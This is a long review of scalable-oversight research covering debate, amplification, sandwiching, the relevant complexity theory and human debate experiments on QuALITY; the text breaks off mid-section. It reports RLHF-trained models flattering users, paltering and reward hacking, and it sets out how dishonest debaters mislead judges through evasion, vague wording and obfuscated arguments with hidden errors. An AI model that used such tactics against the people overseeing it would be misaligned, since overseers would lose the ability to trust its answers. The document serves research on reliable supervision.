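# Debate and sandwiching experiments made possible by strong language models

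## Supervising models that know more than their judges

Scalable oversight means supervising an AI system reliably on tasks where it knows or can do more than its supervisor. Developers already face a mild form of the problem, because they train language models on people's judgments of what the models write, and people miss mistakes. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) sets the goal as supervision that still works after models reach broadly human-level performance.

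Two proposals offered ways to study this by experiment. In debate, which three researchers at OpenAI proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue against each other and a judge picks the winner. Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy proposed in 2021, tests debate and similar methods on models that do better than laypeople but worse than experts. Both needed language models that could argue, mislead or outperform a layperson, and such models arrived only in the 2020s.

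### Where human feedback stops working

The usual way of training on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a sample of a model's outputs. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, and then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The method suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as being helpful. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have indicated that they use or have used RLHF, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026).

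In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three rewards. *R*\* is what the developers want, such as correct answers, and establishing it typically takes several experts with no time limit. *R*<sup>human</sup> is the rating that one person gives in a few minutes. *R*<sup>train</sup> is the automatic substitute for that rating, usually the reward model's prediction, and is the only one of the three that training raises directly.

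If a rater cannot tell a true answer from a convincing false one, both get the same rating, the reward model learns to score them alike, and nothing in training favours the true one. If a confident tone or a well-chosen quotation raises the ratings, the model being trained learns to supply it whether or not the answer is right. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task better. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that in such cases RLHF will train models merely to sound truthful. Giving raters more time and better pay helps only with errors they are able to find.

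There are signs of this in practice. Sharma and colleagues found that raters favour answers matching the user's beliefs, and that this preference partly explains why models tend to agree with users (reviewed in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, 2026). In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that was too flattering to be reliable. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that after RLHF, the share of a model's answers with top marks from evaluators rose by 48%, to more than 80%. Misleading language also became more frequent, including paltering, the use of true statements to give a false impression.

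The most direct experiment has not held up well. Wen and colleagues trained small models with RLHF and asked people to check the outputs, giving them three minutes for an answer about a story and ten for a computer program. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports that the code cut the stories so short that in about 86–88% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer, and that the reward model never saw the story. Chandna and colleagues reran one setting with these faults corrected and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% with no reward hacking. They did not repeat the human ratings.

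Chandna and colleagues still accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that production systems trained on users' reactions have shown it. It remains unclear how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF with paid raters. The case that matters for scalable oversight is one where the model knows the answer and the judge does not. The faulty setup partly resembles this case, since the reward model scored arguments about a story it had not seen, but the model writing those arguments had mostly not seen enough of the story either.

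### Three proposals from 2018

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) is about tasks "beyond human scale", which one person can neither do nor judge, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. Its method, iterated amplification, gives a human several copies of the model being trained. The human splits a hard question into easier ones, the copies answer those, and the human combines the results. The model then learns to produce the combined answer by itself, and copies of the improved model help the human with harder questions. The paper tests the method on five toy algorithmic problems, with a program in place of the human.

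Recursive reward modelling keeps the human rater but adds assistant models to help with evaluation. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of training a model to write a fantasy novel. Reading and grading whole novels is slow, so an assistant model summarises the plot, checks the grammar and follows how the characters develop. The assistant is also trained with human feedback, on tasks simpler than writing a novel. The method rests on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues left open whether an assistant's mistakes would grow into larger ones at the next level of recursion.

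In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) had an opposing debater help the judge instead. Amplification and debate both lead a human through the subquestions that matter, but in amplification an independent copy of the model answers each one, while in debate a debater answers it in defense of a position.

### The debate game

In its simplest form the game runs as follows:

1. Two debaters see a question.
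2. Each states an answer. The answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and each plays to maximise its chance of winning.

Irving and colleagues suggest giving the judge this instruction: "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." They proposed to train the debaters by self-play, in which a model improves by playing against itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did at the board game Go. To save human time, a model trained to predict human verdicts would judge most of the games. After training, the system can give its opening answer without running the debate.

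"AI safety via debate" uses the example of choosing where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge should not decide as soon as the matter looks settled, because it would have looked settled in Bob's favour before Alice mentioned the passport, and in Alice's favour before Bob mentioned the expedited service. Alice also may not switch to Hawaii halfway through, because switching would concede that Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska.

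The proposal depends on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A liar has to defend every statement the opponent attacks, and the opponent has to refute only one. If the claim holds, Irving and colleagues hope that in all of the game's equilibria, where neither debater gains by changing strategy alone, both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They say that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question. A much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent cannot expose, so the two also have to be about equally strong, which self-play largely ensures.

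A handful of statements could settle a hard question if the debaters choose them well. The full case for a vacation spot is a tree in which every answer has objections and every objection has replies. With ten possible statements at each turn, six turns allow a million lines of argument, and the judge reads only one. That line is evidence about the rest because Bob raises the objection he thinks most likely to win. If Alice can answer it, his weaker objections would probably have failed too. Irving and colleagues compare this with Go, where a novice cannot tell whether an opening move was good but can watch two strong players finish the game and count the score. They prove that, in an idealised version with perfect debaters, a judge with modest computing power could settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes problems far too hard for that judge alone.

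When a debater misses the decisive objection, the judge can infer little about the rest of the tree from the line of argument they read. The quality of the debaters therefore matters a great deal in the experiments, and a poor result with weak debaters is hard to interpret.

In the original game, both debaters may defend the same answer, and neither has to lie. Experimenters usually change this rule by assigning one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one, so that they can measure how often the judge chooses correctly.

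### Sandwiching

Checking whether a judge decided correctly requires someone who knows the right answer, so it cannot be done on tasks where a model outperforms everyone alive. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed practising on tasks where experts can still check the result. Cotra's starting point was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. It had been trained on so much medical text that it could plausibly give better health advice than strangers on the internet, but by default it continued a prompt as a random internet user might.

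A sandwiching experiment has three roles, which Bowman and colleagues later spelled out:

- The non-experts understand the task and want to do it well, but lack some knowledge or skill that it requires. They use the oversight method under test to get reliable work out of the model.
- The model has most or all of the missing knowledge or skill, but nobody can count on it to apply it faithfully.
- The experts can do the task and judge it. They stay out until the end, when they check how well the non-experts did.

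The non-experts are not allowed to consult the experts or anything the experts have written. In one of Cotra's examples, people who cannot code try to get a model to program as well as it does after expert software engineers train it. In another, people who barely know French supervise translation between French and English. The hope is that a method that works without the experts' help will still work when there are no experts to ask, but this inference drew criticism from the start. Cotra also warned that the models of 2021 might be too weak to help evaluators, take part in debates, or do anything beyond what people could check for themselves.

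### What debate has to beat

A judge who does well after a debate might have done as well without it, so experiments need baselines. The simplest is direct question answering, in which the judge answers alone. For questions about a text, testing the judge without the text shows how well they can do by guessing and using general knowledge, while testing them with the full text shows how well a fully informed judge could do.

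Consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes the opponent from debate. A single adviser, the consultant, argues for one of two answers, and the judge can ask questions before deciding. The consultant's answer is assigned at random, so it is wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's text allowance so that the judge could see as much argument per round as in a debate. They meant consultancy to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which a non-expert faces one unreliable source and nobody is there to object. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that everyday chatbot use has the same structure, because a person has to decide whether to accept one model's answer.

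Unlike an ordinary chatbot, the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it will score 50%. In open consultancy, the model argues for the answer it has chosen itself, and a judge who always believes it will score as well as the model does, which could be 90%. Debate can therefore beat consultancy by a wide margin and still be no improvement on trusting the model. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason. They also used open consultancy to see whether a judge would accept the model's own mistakes.

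Experimenters also need debaters who know more or reason better than the judge. Many have used information asymmetry, giving the debaters a text or fact that the judge cannot see. The debaters might read a whole story while the judge sees only their arguments and the short verified quotations they choose. This creates a gap even between people of equal ability. This kind of gap is easier to close than some others, because one well-chosen quotation can give the judge the missing fact, whereas a judge who cannot follow a proof may gain nothing from seeing more of it. Kenton and colleagues expect future AI systems to surpass people in mathematical and logical reasoning as well as in knowledge, and they argue for testing debate on gaps in reasoning too.

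### The QuALITY questions

Many of these experiments take their questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset built to test the understanding of long texts. It has 6,737 multiple-choice questions on 381 texts, which average about 5,000 words, counting punctuation marks as words. Most of the texts are stories from Project Gutenberg, largely science fiction, and the rest are mainly magazine articles and other nonfiction. Paid writers read each text in full and wrote questions with four answer options.

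Two groups of annotators then tested every question. One group had no time limit, and Pang and colleagues kept a question only if most of that group found it clear and a majority agreed on the answer. The other group had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and 5 more to choose an answer. The questions that most of this second group got wrong form the hard subset, about half of the total. One of them is about how a woman named Sara feels about a Chevrolet advertisement. She regrets reacting before she had watched all of it, but a skimming reader could easily choose the wrong option that says the advertisement's glorification of the military upsets her.

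These features suit debate well. The answers are reliable, so the dataset's answer key can replace the experts in a sandwiching experiment. The plots are invented, so a judge who has not read the story can rarely guess the answer. Experimenters usually cut the four options to two, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The questions were also hard for models in 2021. The best one Pang and colleagues tested got 55.4% right, compared with 93.5% for people, and most models could process only a few hundred words at once. Two years later, Michael and colleagues could give a version of GPT-4 the entire story and have it debate.

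### Three abilities the tests required

To stand in for the people in these designs, a language model needs three abilities. It has to argue well, including by finding the decisive objection. It has to be able to hide or misrepresent evidence when its side is wrong, because catching a clumsy liar is little evidence that a judge could catch a skilled one. And it has to outperform a non-expert at the task itself, which sandwiching requires. Information asymmetry can create this last advantage artificially, but it can't make up for a model's weakness at arguing or lying.

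Irving and colleagues' eventual goal was debate in ordinary language, but in 2018 they wrote that unrestricted dialogue models "remain far from human performance" and that even evaluating them was difficult. They therefore started with images. In their first experiment, on handwritten digits, the debaters revealed single pixels and used no language beyond naming a digit. Most AI systems were also weaker than people at most tasks, so the researchers replaced "thinks better" with "knows more", as they put it, by giving the debaters a picture that the judge could not see.

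## Theory, a toy experiment and people as stand-ins

Before language models could argue one side of a debate, researchers studied debate using mathematics, a game about pictures and people as debaters. The mathematics showed how much a weak judge could learn from perfect debaters. The human debaters then found a way to win with false arguments that the theory's assumptions had excluded, and theorists have been working on that problem since.

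### From P to PSPACE

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of the question. Irving and colleagues used it to work out how far debate could extend the range of problems a judge can decide. They replaced the human judge with a program, H, that reads a statement and outputs "true" or "false". H runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, while the debaters can compute anything.

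Working alone, H can answer the questions in the class P. If a debater may first show it a proposed solution, H can also settle questions in NP, whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find, as with a very large sudoku. An opponent extends this further. Alice now wins only if she can make a statement to which Bob has no good reply, and Bob's reply may expose a flaw that H would have missed. Each further statement moves the game up a level:

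| Statements before H decides | When the answer is "yes" | Class | Comparable training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | H accepts the question as it stands | P | Supervised learning from human answers |
| 1 | Alice has a statement that H accepts | NP | Reinforcement learning from human judgments |
| 2 | Alice has a statement that survives every reply by Bob | Σ₂P | Two-round games |
| *n* | Alice can win a game of *n* alternating statements | Σₙ P | *n*-round games |
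| Any number polynomial in the question's length | Alice can win the longer game | PSPACE | Games of variable length |

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Examples include perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves, and simulating a physical process for an exponential number of steps if the description of its state stays short. The theorem is that for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play in the debate game gives the right answer. The proof is two lines long, because it is a textbook result that every PSPACE problem can be written as such a game.

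### Counting primes by halving

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a debate about how many prime numbers there are up to some limit. In a small version, Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are actually six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She must split the range in half and give a count for each half. Bob then picks the half he disputes, and Alice must split that one.

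| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her counts for the halves | True counts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

Alice now claims that 15 is prime. The judge sees that it is 3 × 5, and Alice loses. She could have hidden the extra prime somewhere else, but her counts for the two halves must add up to a total that is too high, so at least one of them is always wrong. If she had said six at the start, Bob would have had no winning reply. The judge only has to add small numbers and check whether one number is prime at the end. Sixteen numbers take four halvings, and a million take about twenty.

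However, Bob has to know which half contains the error. With sixteen numbers, he can find out by counting. For all numbers up to 2<sup>n</sup>, the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2<sup>n/2</sup> steps, which is already infeasible when *n* is 200. The theorem assumes that both debaters can still tell which half contains the error, that they play perfectly, and that the judge's final check is correct.

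For these reasons Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only". They do not expect any practical system to solve all of PSPACE. They conclude from the theorem that a weak judge need not limit what a strong system can learn, so the limits could lie in the system and its training. They also point out a gap unrelated to computing power. Halving works for a simulation in which each step follows strictly from the last. If the steps involve chance, a dishonest Alice can choose the random events so that every step looks plausible while the final outcome is extremely improbable. Human judges add a further complication, since people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe.

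### Debating a digit one pixel at a time

The 2018 experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that Irving and colleagues had trained to recognise a digit from a few of its nonzero pixels, chosen at random. It was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 48.2% of the time with four.

Two debaters saw the whole image. One named the correct digit and the other a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. Neither could change a pixel, but the dishonest debater could choose the pixels that best fitted the false digit. The debater whose digit the judge scored higher won. Both debaters were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before every move and could see how the judge would score each one. The programs debated each image with each of the nine wrong digits, and the honest debater won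 the image only if it beat all nine.

Debate raised the judge's accuracy to 88.9% with six pixels and 85.2% with four. Much of the gain came from making the liar name a digit in advance. When the liar didn't have to name one and won if the judge chose any wrong digit, accuracy was 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The honest debater did slightly better moving second, winning 90.4% of six-pixel games compared with 87.4% when it moved first. Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 passed easily for an 8, probably because the rules allowed only nonzero pixels, so the honest debater couldn't show the judge an empty spot where an 8 would have ink.

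The experiment shows that honesty can have an advantage when both sides search well and the evidence cannot be faked. Irving and colleagues compared debate only with randomly chosen pixels, so it is unclear how much the opponent contributed. A single honest adviser choosing all six pixels might have done as well or better, and a single liar might have done great damage, but they tested neither. The debaters could consult the judge while planning, so the experiment is not evidence that training would produce debaters this good. It also did not involve words whose meaning could shift, or arguments long enough to hide a mistake.

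### People in place of models

Irving and colleagues also built a website for a similar game between people. Only the debaters can see a photograph of a cat or a dog. They argue in ordinary language about which it is, and each may reveal one pixel to the judge. Suppose Alice points out the cat's green eye and Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice can answer that grass would continue above or below the eye. They keep arguing until they disagree about the colour of a single point, which she reveals. In informal play the honest debater usually won.

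Irving and Askell (2019) made the general case for such experiments in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They argued that much of the uncertainty about debate concerned the human judge, whom researchers could study without any machine learning. They expected debate to amplify the judge's strengths and weaknesses. A judge who can follow an argument and give up a mistaken belief would reach answers they could not have found alone, while a biased judge would reward debaters for appealing to that bias. Debate might therefore work only with judges above some threshold of ability. Irving and Askell called this only an intuition, and they did not know whether people are above the threshold.

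They also listed what a good test needs besides a known right answer and debaters who know more than the judge. A wrong answer has to be plausible. The full argument has to be too long to fit into the debate, since otherwise the honest side could write out a proof. The judge has to be able to check at least some facts, so the result of a coin toss that only the debaters saw can't be usefully debated. The debaters also have to be good at lying.

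Human liars also give themselves away in ways that an AI might not. In the cat-or-dog game, a judge could ask both players to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, which is easy for someone describing a real picture and hard for someone inventing one. Irving and Askell therefore did not treat the honest player's success in that game as a finding. To reduce such signs in a debate about theoretical computer science, they had the debaters write most of it without talking to a judge, then showed the transcript to laypeople. Even the one layperson who had been present chose the liar. This judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater didn't correct the misunderstanding because they never learned of it. In a second debate, Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions throughout.

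### The physics debates at OpenAI

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI began testing debate on physics puzzles. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes the first stage. The questions came from the book *Thinking Physics* and needed careful reasoning but little calculation. One was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts (it stays the same). Researchers and paid contractors played the debaters, one honestly defending the right answer and the other defending a wrong one. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

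In the first version, the debaters exchanged free-text messages of up to 350 characters, and crowd workers judged the transcripts but hurried. The results were still unreliable with better judges, who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The dishonest debater ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or asked new ones to draw attention away from the weak part of the case.

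The team then imposed a structure close to the halving game. In each round, a debater supports an answer with two to four claims and objects to the opponent's claims. One disputed objection becomes the subject of the next round, and the judge decides the whole debate based on the last round, which is the narrowest. These rules made evasion harder, but they gave the dishonest debater a reason to be vague.

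Barnes and colleagues show the trick with prime numbers. A debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four, and says that two of them lie "between 5 and 10". That second claim is true only if the range includes 5, but then the argument has counted 5 twice. A dishonest debater wants to choose the meaning after seeing which part the opponent attacks. In the physics debates, "the iceberg's displacement" worked the same way, because it could refer to the ice alone or to the ice and the air inside it.

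Their remedy was cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from the moment the opponent made the statement at issue. Because the copy has not seen the later attack, it cannot tailor its answer to it, so a liar has to settle on one meaning early or risk a contradiction. In theory, this extends the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long. Since people are hard to copy, the team let human debaters return to an earlier point and replay the debate when an answer surprised them. It also proposed giving each debater a partner who would see only the earlier part and answer in the debater's place.

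The team chose to look for failures and repair the rules, which was faster than running statistical comparisons with baselines. The work is therefore better evidence of how people cheat in debates than of how often judges are right.

### Errors that neither debater can find

One kind of cheating still worked after all the repairs. In a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes, Barnes played both sides. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure, to argue that one jet goes farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong, because without friction it would make a perpetual-motion machine possible, but she could not find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem*, report that as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct arguments like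 this for every physics question they had been studying. These obfuscated arguments are long and contain a mistake that neither debater can find.

The liar does not have to know where the error is either. Barnes and Christiano describe a method in formal logic. To defend a false conclusion F, the liar picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false and that neither debater can check. The liar then claims that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is wrong. If A is true, the second claim is wrong, because F is false. If A is false, the first claim is wrong and the second is right, because in logic a false statement implies anything. The liar defends each claim in the same way, using new statements that nobody can check.

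After ten rounds of splitting there are 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 claims, and one of them is false. Suppose a debate follows a single line through the ten levels, as in the prime-counting game. The honest debater has to guess at every split, and reaches the false claim with probability 1 in 1,024. In the other 99.9% of debates, the judge examines a true claim and the liar wins. Repeating the debate does not help much, because an even chance of finding the error requires checking 512 claims, half the argument. If 100 of the 1,024 claims were false, about 22 random checks would find one of them 90% of the time.

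The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because an honest one may also have a thousand steps that all have to be right. A dishonest opponent can say that it probably contains a mistake somewhere, as an honest debater would about an obfuscated argument. In both cases, almost every step the judge examines is correct.

Some obfuscated arguments look suspicious. A computer can quickly show that a large number is not prime, even when finding its factors would take far too long. A liar can claim that such a number is prime because it has no factor below some value X and none above it, and the honest debater cannot tell which half of the claim is false. Barnes and Christiano think that a judge might reject this argument, since the honest debater can explain that testing for primes is much easier than factoring. In the physics debates, the honest side often had no such explanation. An expert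 may distrust an approach after seeing many similar problems, but a layperson cannot check that experience.

The evidence comes from a small team working on one kind of question, and when readers asked whether other experts could find the flaws in the arguments, they were told that nobody had tested this systematically. But the logical method for constructing these arguments does not depend on physics. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only for arguments that are short enough to search for errors or robust enough to survive a few of them. They believed that many important decisions cannot be justified by arguments of either kind. In complexity theory terms, limiting debaters to realistic computing power shrinks the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to MA, roughly the problems whose full solution a debater can write down for a judge to check.

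### Writing out the whole argument

The first theoretical reply is *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), which is about computations in which some steps call for a human judgment, such as whether a clause in a contract means what its author intended. In outline, Alice writes down every step of her argument, Bob points to one that he says is wrong, and the judge looks only at that step. The researchers prove that this kind of debate can verify any polynomial-time computation with a constant number of human judgments, so a longer contract does not need more of the judge's time. The honest debater also needs only polynomial time to win, even against a liar with unlimited computing power, whereas the 2018 theorem required unlimited power on the honest side too.

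Obfuscation fails here because Bob can go through the steps one at a time and find the bad one. To do this, he must be able to predict how a person would judge each step. An argument that rests on statements nobody can check does not qualify, so Alice would also have to write out the case for those statements, until a person could judge every step. For a large computer program, this would mean documentation complete enough to answer any criticism in advance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a version in which human judgments vary at random, and confirm its main theorem with the proof checker Lean.

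The same technique means the judge has to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits a judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly. In a debate about a computation with about a million logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one, Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge reads 23 bits out of more than a million, 20 for the number of that gate and three for its output and two inputs.

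In general, the number of bits is at most three more than the logarithm of the number of gates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that for every problem debate can decide efficiently, essentially the PSPACE of the 2018 theorem, the judge needs only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. The judge needs at least about that logarithm when the answer depends on every bit of the question. These results assume all-powerful debaters, a judge who makes no errors, and a precisely defined task. They therefore don't cover obfuscated arguments, which arise when the debaters' power is limited. A bit from a logic gate is also much easier to check than a sentence.

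### Arguments that survive a few errors

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) deals with arguments too long to write out. Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, now estimates how likely each one is to be true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim for the next round and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. If she is right, she earns a reward proportional to his error. In the last round, a human judgment replaces Bob's estimate.

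Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims and one is false, but nobody knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each has a 10% chance of being false. By his estimate her main claim fails, so to profit she has to show that his numbers are wrong. The subclaim she picks is probably true, in which case Bob's 90% estimate was off by only 10 percentage points. If she again hides an error among ten subclaims in the next round, his estimate will be off by at most one percentage point, so an error that Alice cannot find herself no longer earns her much.

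Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every strategy Alice might use, Bob has one that keeps her average reward low and needs computing power comparable to hers. "Comparable" is a loose description, because their bound on Bob's computation contains the factor 2<sup>3q</sup>, where *q* is the number of subclaims in a round. The factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the method suits arguments that divide into a few parts at a time.

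An honest Alice has a different problem, because Bob can spread doubt over many true subclaims. She is sure to come out ahead only if she knows the answers to her subclaims and her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities cannot greatly affect the conclusion. The number ρ measures this stability. If each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of changing.

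If 60 of 90 studies of a drug find that it works, overturning 15 of those 60 removes the majority. When the 15 are picked at random, each of the 60 has a 1 in 4 chance of being overturned and the majority is certain to disappear, so ρ is 4. In an argument of 1,024 steps that all have to be right, one error at a random step is certain to invalidate the conclusion, but each step has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of being wrong, so ρ is 1,024. Under this protocol Alice loses on average with an argument like that even when it is correct, because the rules provide no way to distinguish it from an obfuscated one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safer mistake. They also argue that nobody should rely on a chain of imprecise human judgments that a single error could invalidate.

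The main theorem in an earlier preprint contained an error caused by the definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected it, and a revised version appeared in July 2026. In October, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presented a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. After Alice divides her claim into subclaims, Bob can either show that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them, in which case Alice loses at once, or choose a subclaim at random for the next round, using probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument.

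If Alice claims that 60 of the 90 studies support the drug when a majority do not, at least 15 of those 60 claims must be false, and Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking one. If she claims 50 out of 99, a single false claim could decide the result, and Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive. When the argument has three levels, each with ρ = 4, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie. About 190 debates would catch it 95% of the time. A complete check of three levels with 90 subclaims each would cover 729,000 items.

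The new guarantee is also stronger. The 2025 theorem limits Alice's reward only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy depends on knowing hers. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is the best strategy on each individual question, whatever the opponent does. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box that answers questions and has no known structure. If an argument has 1,024 steps that must all hold, and there is no more robust way to make the same case, judging it still takes on the order of a thousand checks. This agrees with what Barnes and Christiano found, and it means obfuscated arguments remain a problem for long chains of reasoning unless theorists can assume more about how people judge.

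All of these protocols also rely on the human's verdict on the last small claim. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) models a judge who can be misled, because the judge counts up the evidence without allowing for how the debaters selected it. Each debater mainly wants the judge to choose its answer and cares only slightly whether that answer is right. With two debaters and two possible answers, both tell the truth if evidence for the true answer is slightly more convincing to the judge, and both lie if it is slightly less convincing. With three debaters, the majority can present more evidence than the minority, and the result depends instead on whether the debaters slightly prefer the judge to be right or wrong. Debaters in this model can only add evidence for their own answers and cannot rebut each other, so it does not test the claim that a lie is hard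 to defend once an opponent attacks it.

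## Debates between people over a text the judge has not read

In 2022 a group at New York University began using the QuALITY questions to measure how often judges choose the right answer, which the physics debates had not measured. The group found that debate did not help judges in its first two experiments, but did in a third, in 2023, which had quite different rules.

*A Small Negative Result on Debate* (Bowman, 2022) describes the work as a step towards sandwiching, in which the judges lack reading time rather than expertise. Reading one of the stories takes about 20 minutes, and the aim was to get reliable answers from people who had not spent that time. The language models of early 2022 handled long texts poorly, so the group paid people to write the arguments, expecting to learn more that way about whether debate could work at all. The arguments did not help, and because people wrote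 them, weak models cannot be the reason.

### Ninety seconds with the story

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced freelance writers. Each writer read a story and argued in at most 500 characters for either the correct answer or a tempting wrong one, with one to three supporting quotations. When a judge chose the answer a writer had argued for, the writer earned 10 cents if it was correct and 50 cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

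One question was what shows that Si, a space pilot, is humble. The correct answer is that he does not realise people at a fashionable bar would see him as a celebrity. The wrong answer is his quaint behaviour at a banquet where he receives a gold watch. The person defending the wrong answer quoted real passages in which Si shows little interest in gold watches or a higher standard of living. These passages make him look modest but do not settle the question.

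The judges were 194 crowdworkers. They could read the question and the two answers for as long as they liked, and then had 90 seconds with the full story. They rotated through three versions of the task but never saw the same question twice. The first version showed only the story. The second added quotations for both answers, which workers could click to find in the text. The third also added the written arguments. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the questions grouped by how Parrish and colleagues had picked the wrong option.

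| What the judge saw | Wrong option tempted both skimmers and full readers | Tempted skimmers only | Tempted full readers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 68.0 | 70.2 | 62.5 |
| Story and quotations | 73.3 | 74.0 | 72.3 |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 71.7 | 71.2 | 67.7 |

Quotations raised accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points. Judges who also had the arguments did 2 to 5 points worse than those with quotations alone, and Parrish and colleagues concluded that the arguments had no clear effect.

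Lack of time is not an obvious explanation. When shown the arguments, half the judges answered within 57 seconds, and in a pilot with other judges, limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds made little difference. Distrust doesn't explain much either. Of 91 judges who answered a survey, 51 said they had used the arguments and 21 said they had ignored them, mostly because they found them misleading. Neither choice was associated with higher accuracy. Judges chose an answer slightly more often when its argument was longer, but arguments for correct and incorrect answers were about equally long, so this preference could not help them.

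Parrish and colleagues suspected that the format was at fault, because the two writers had worked independently and nobody had pointed out what was wrong with the misleading argument. In a comment on Bowman's post, Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, wrote that he strongly suspected debates with several turns could handle these questions. He added that if they could not, he would have a significant reason to revise his view of debate or of human reasoning.

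Beth Barnes, who had worked on the physics debates, was more doubtful. She had tried debates about long texts, and when the question was whether a story implied something, people often could not say what in the text had convinced them. The evidence could also be spread over many quotations that each proved little, leaving the honest debater to estimate how much they proved together.

### Adding a counter-argument

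For the second experiment, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired professional writers to attack the existing arguments. In one question about an alien ship's main concern, the correct answer is that it wants to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters. The wrong answer replaces the masters with bounty hunters, and the writer countered that the story never mentions any.

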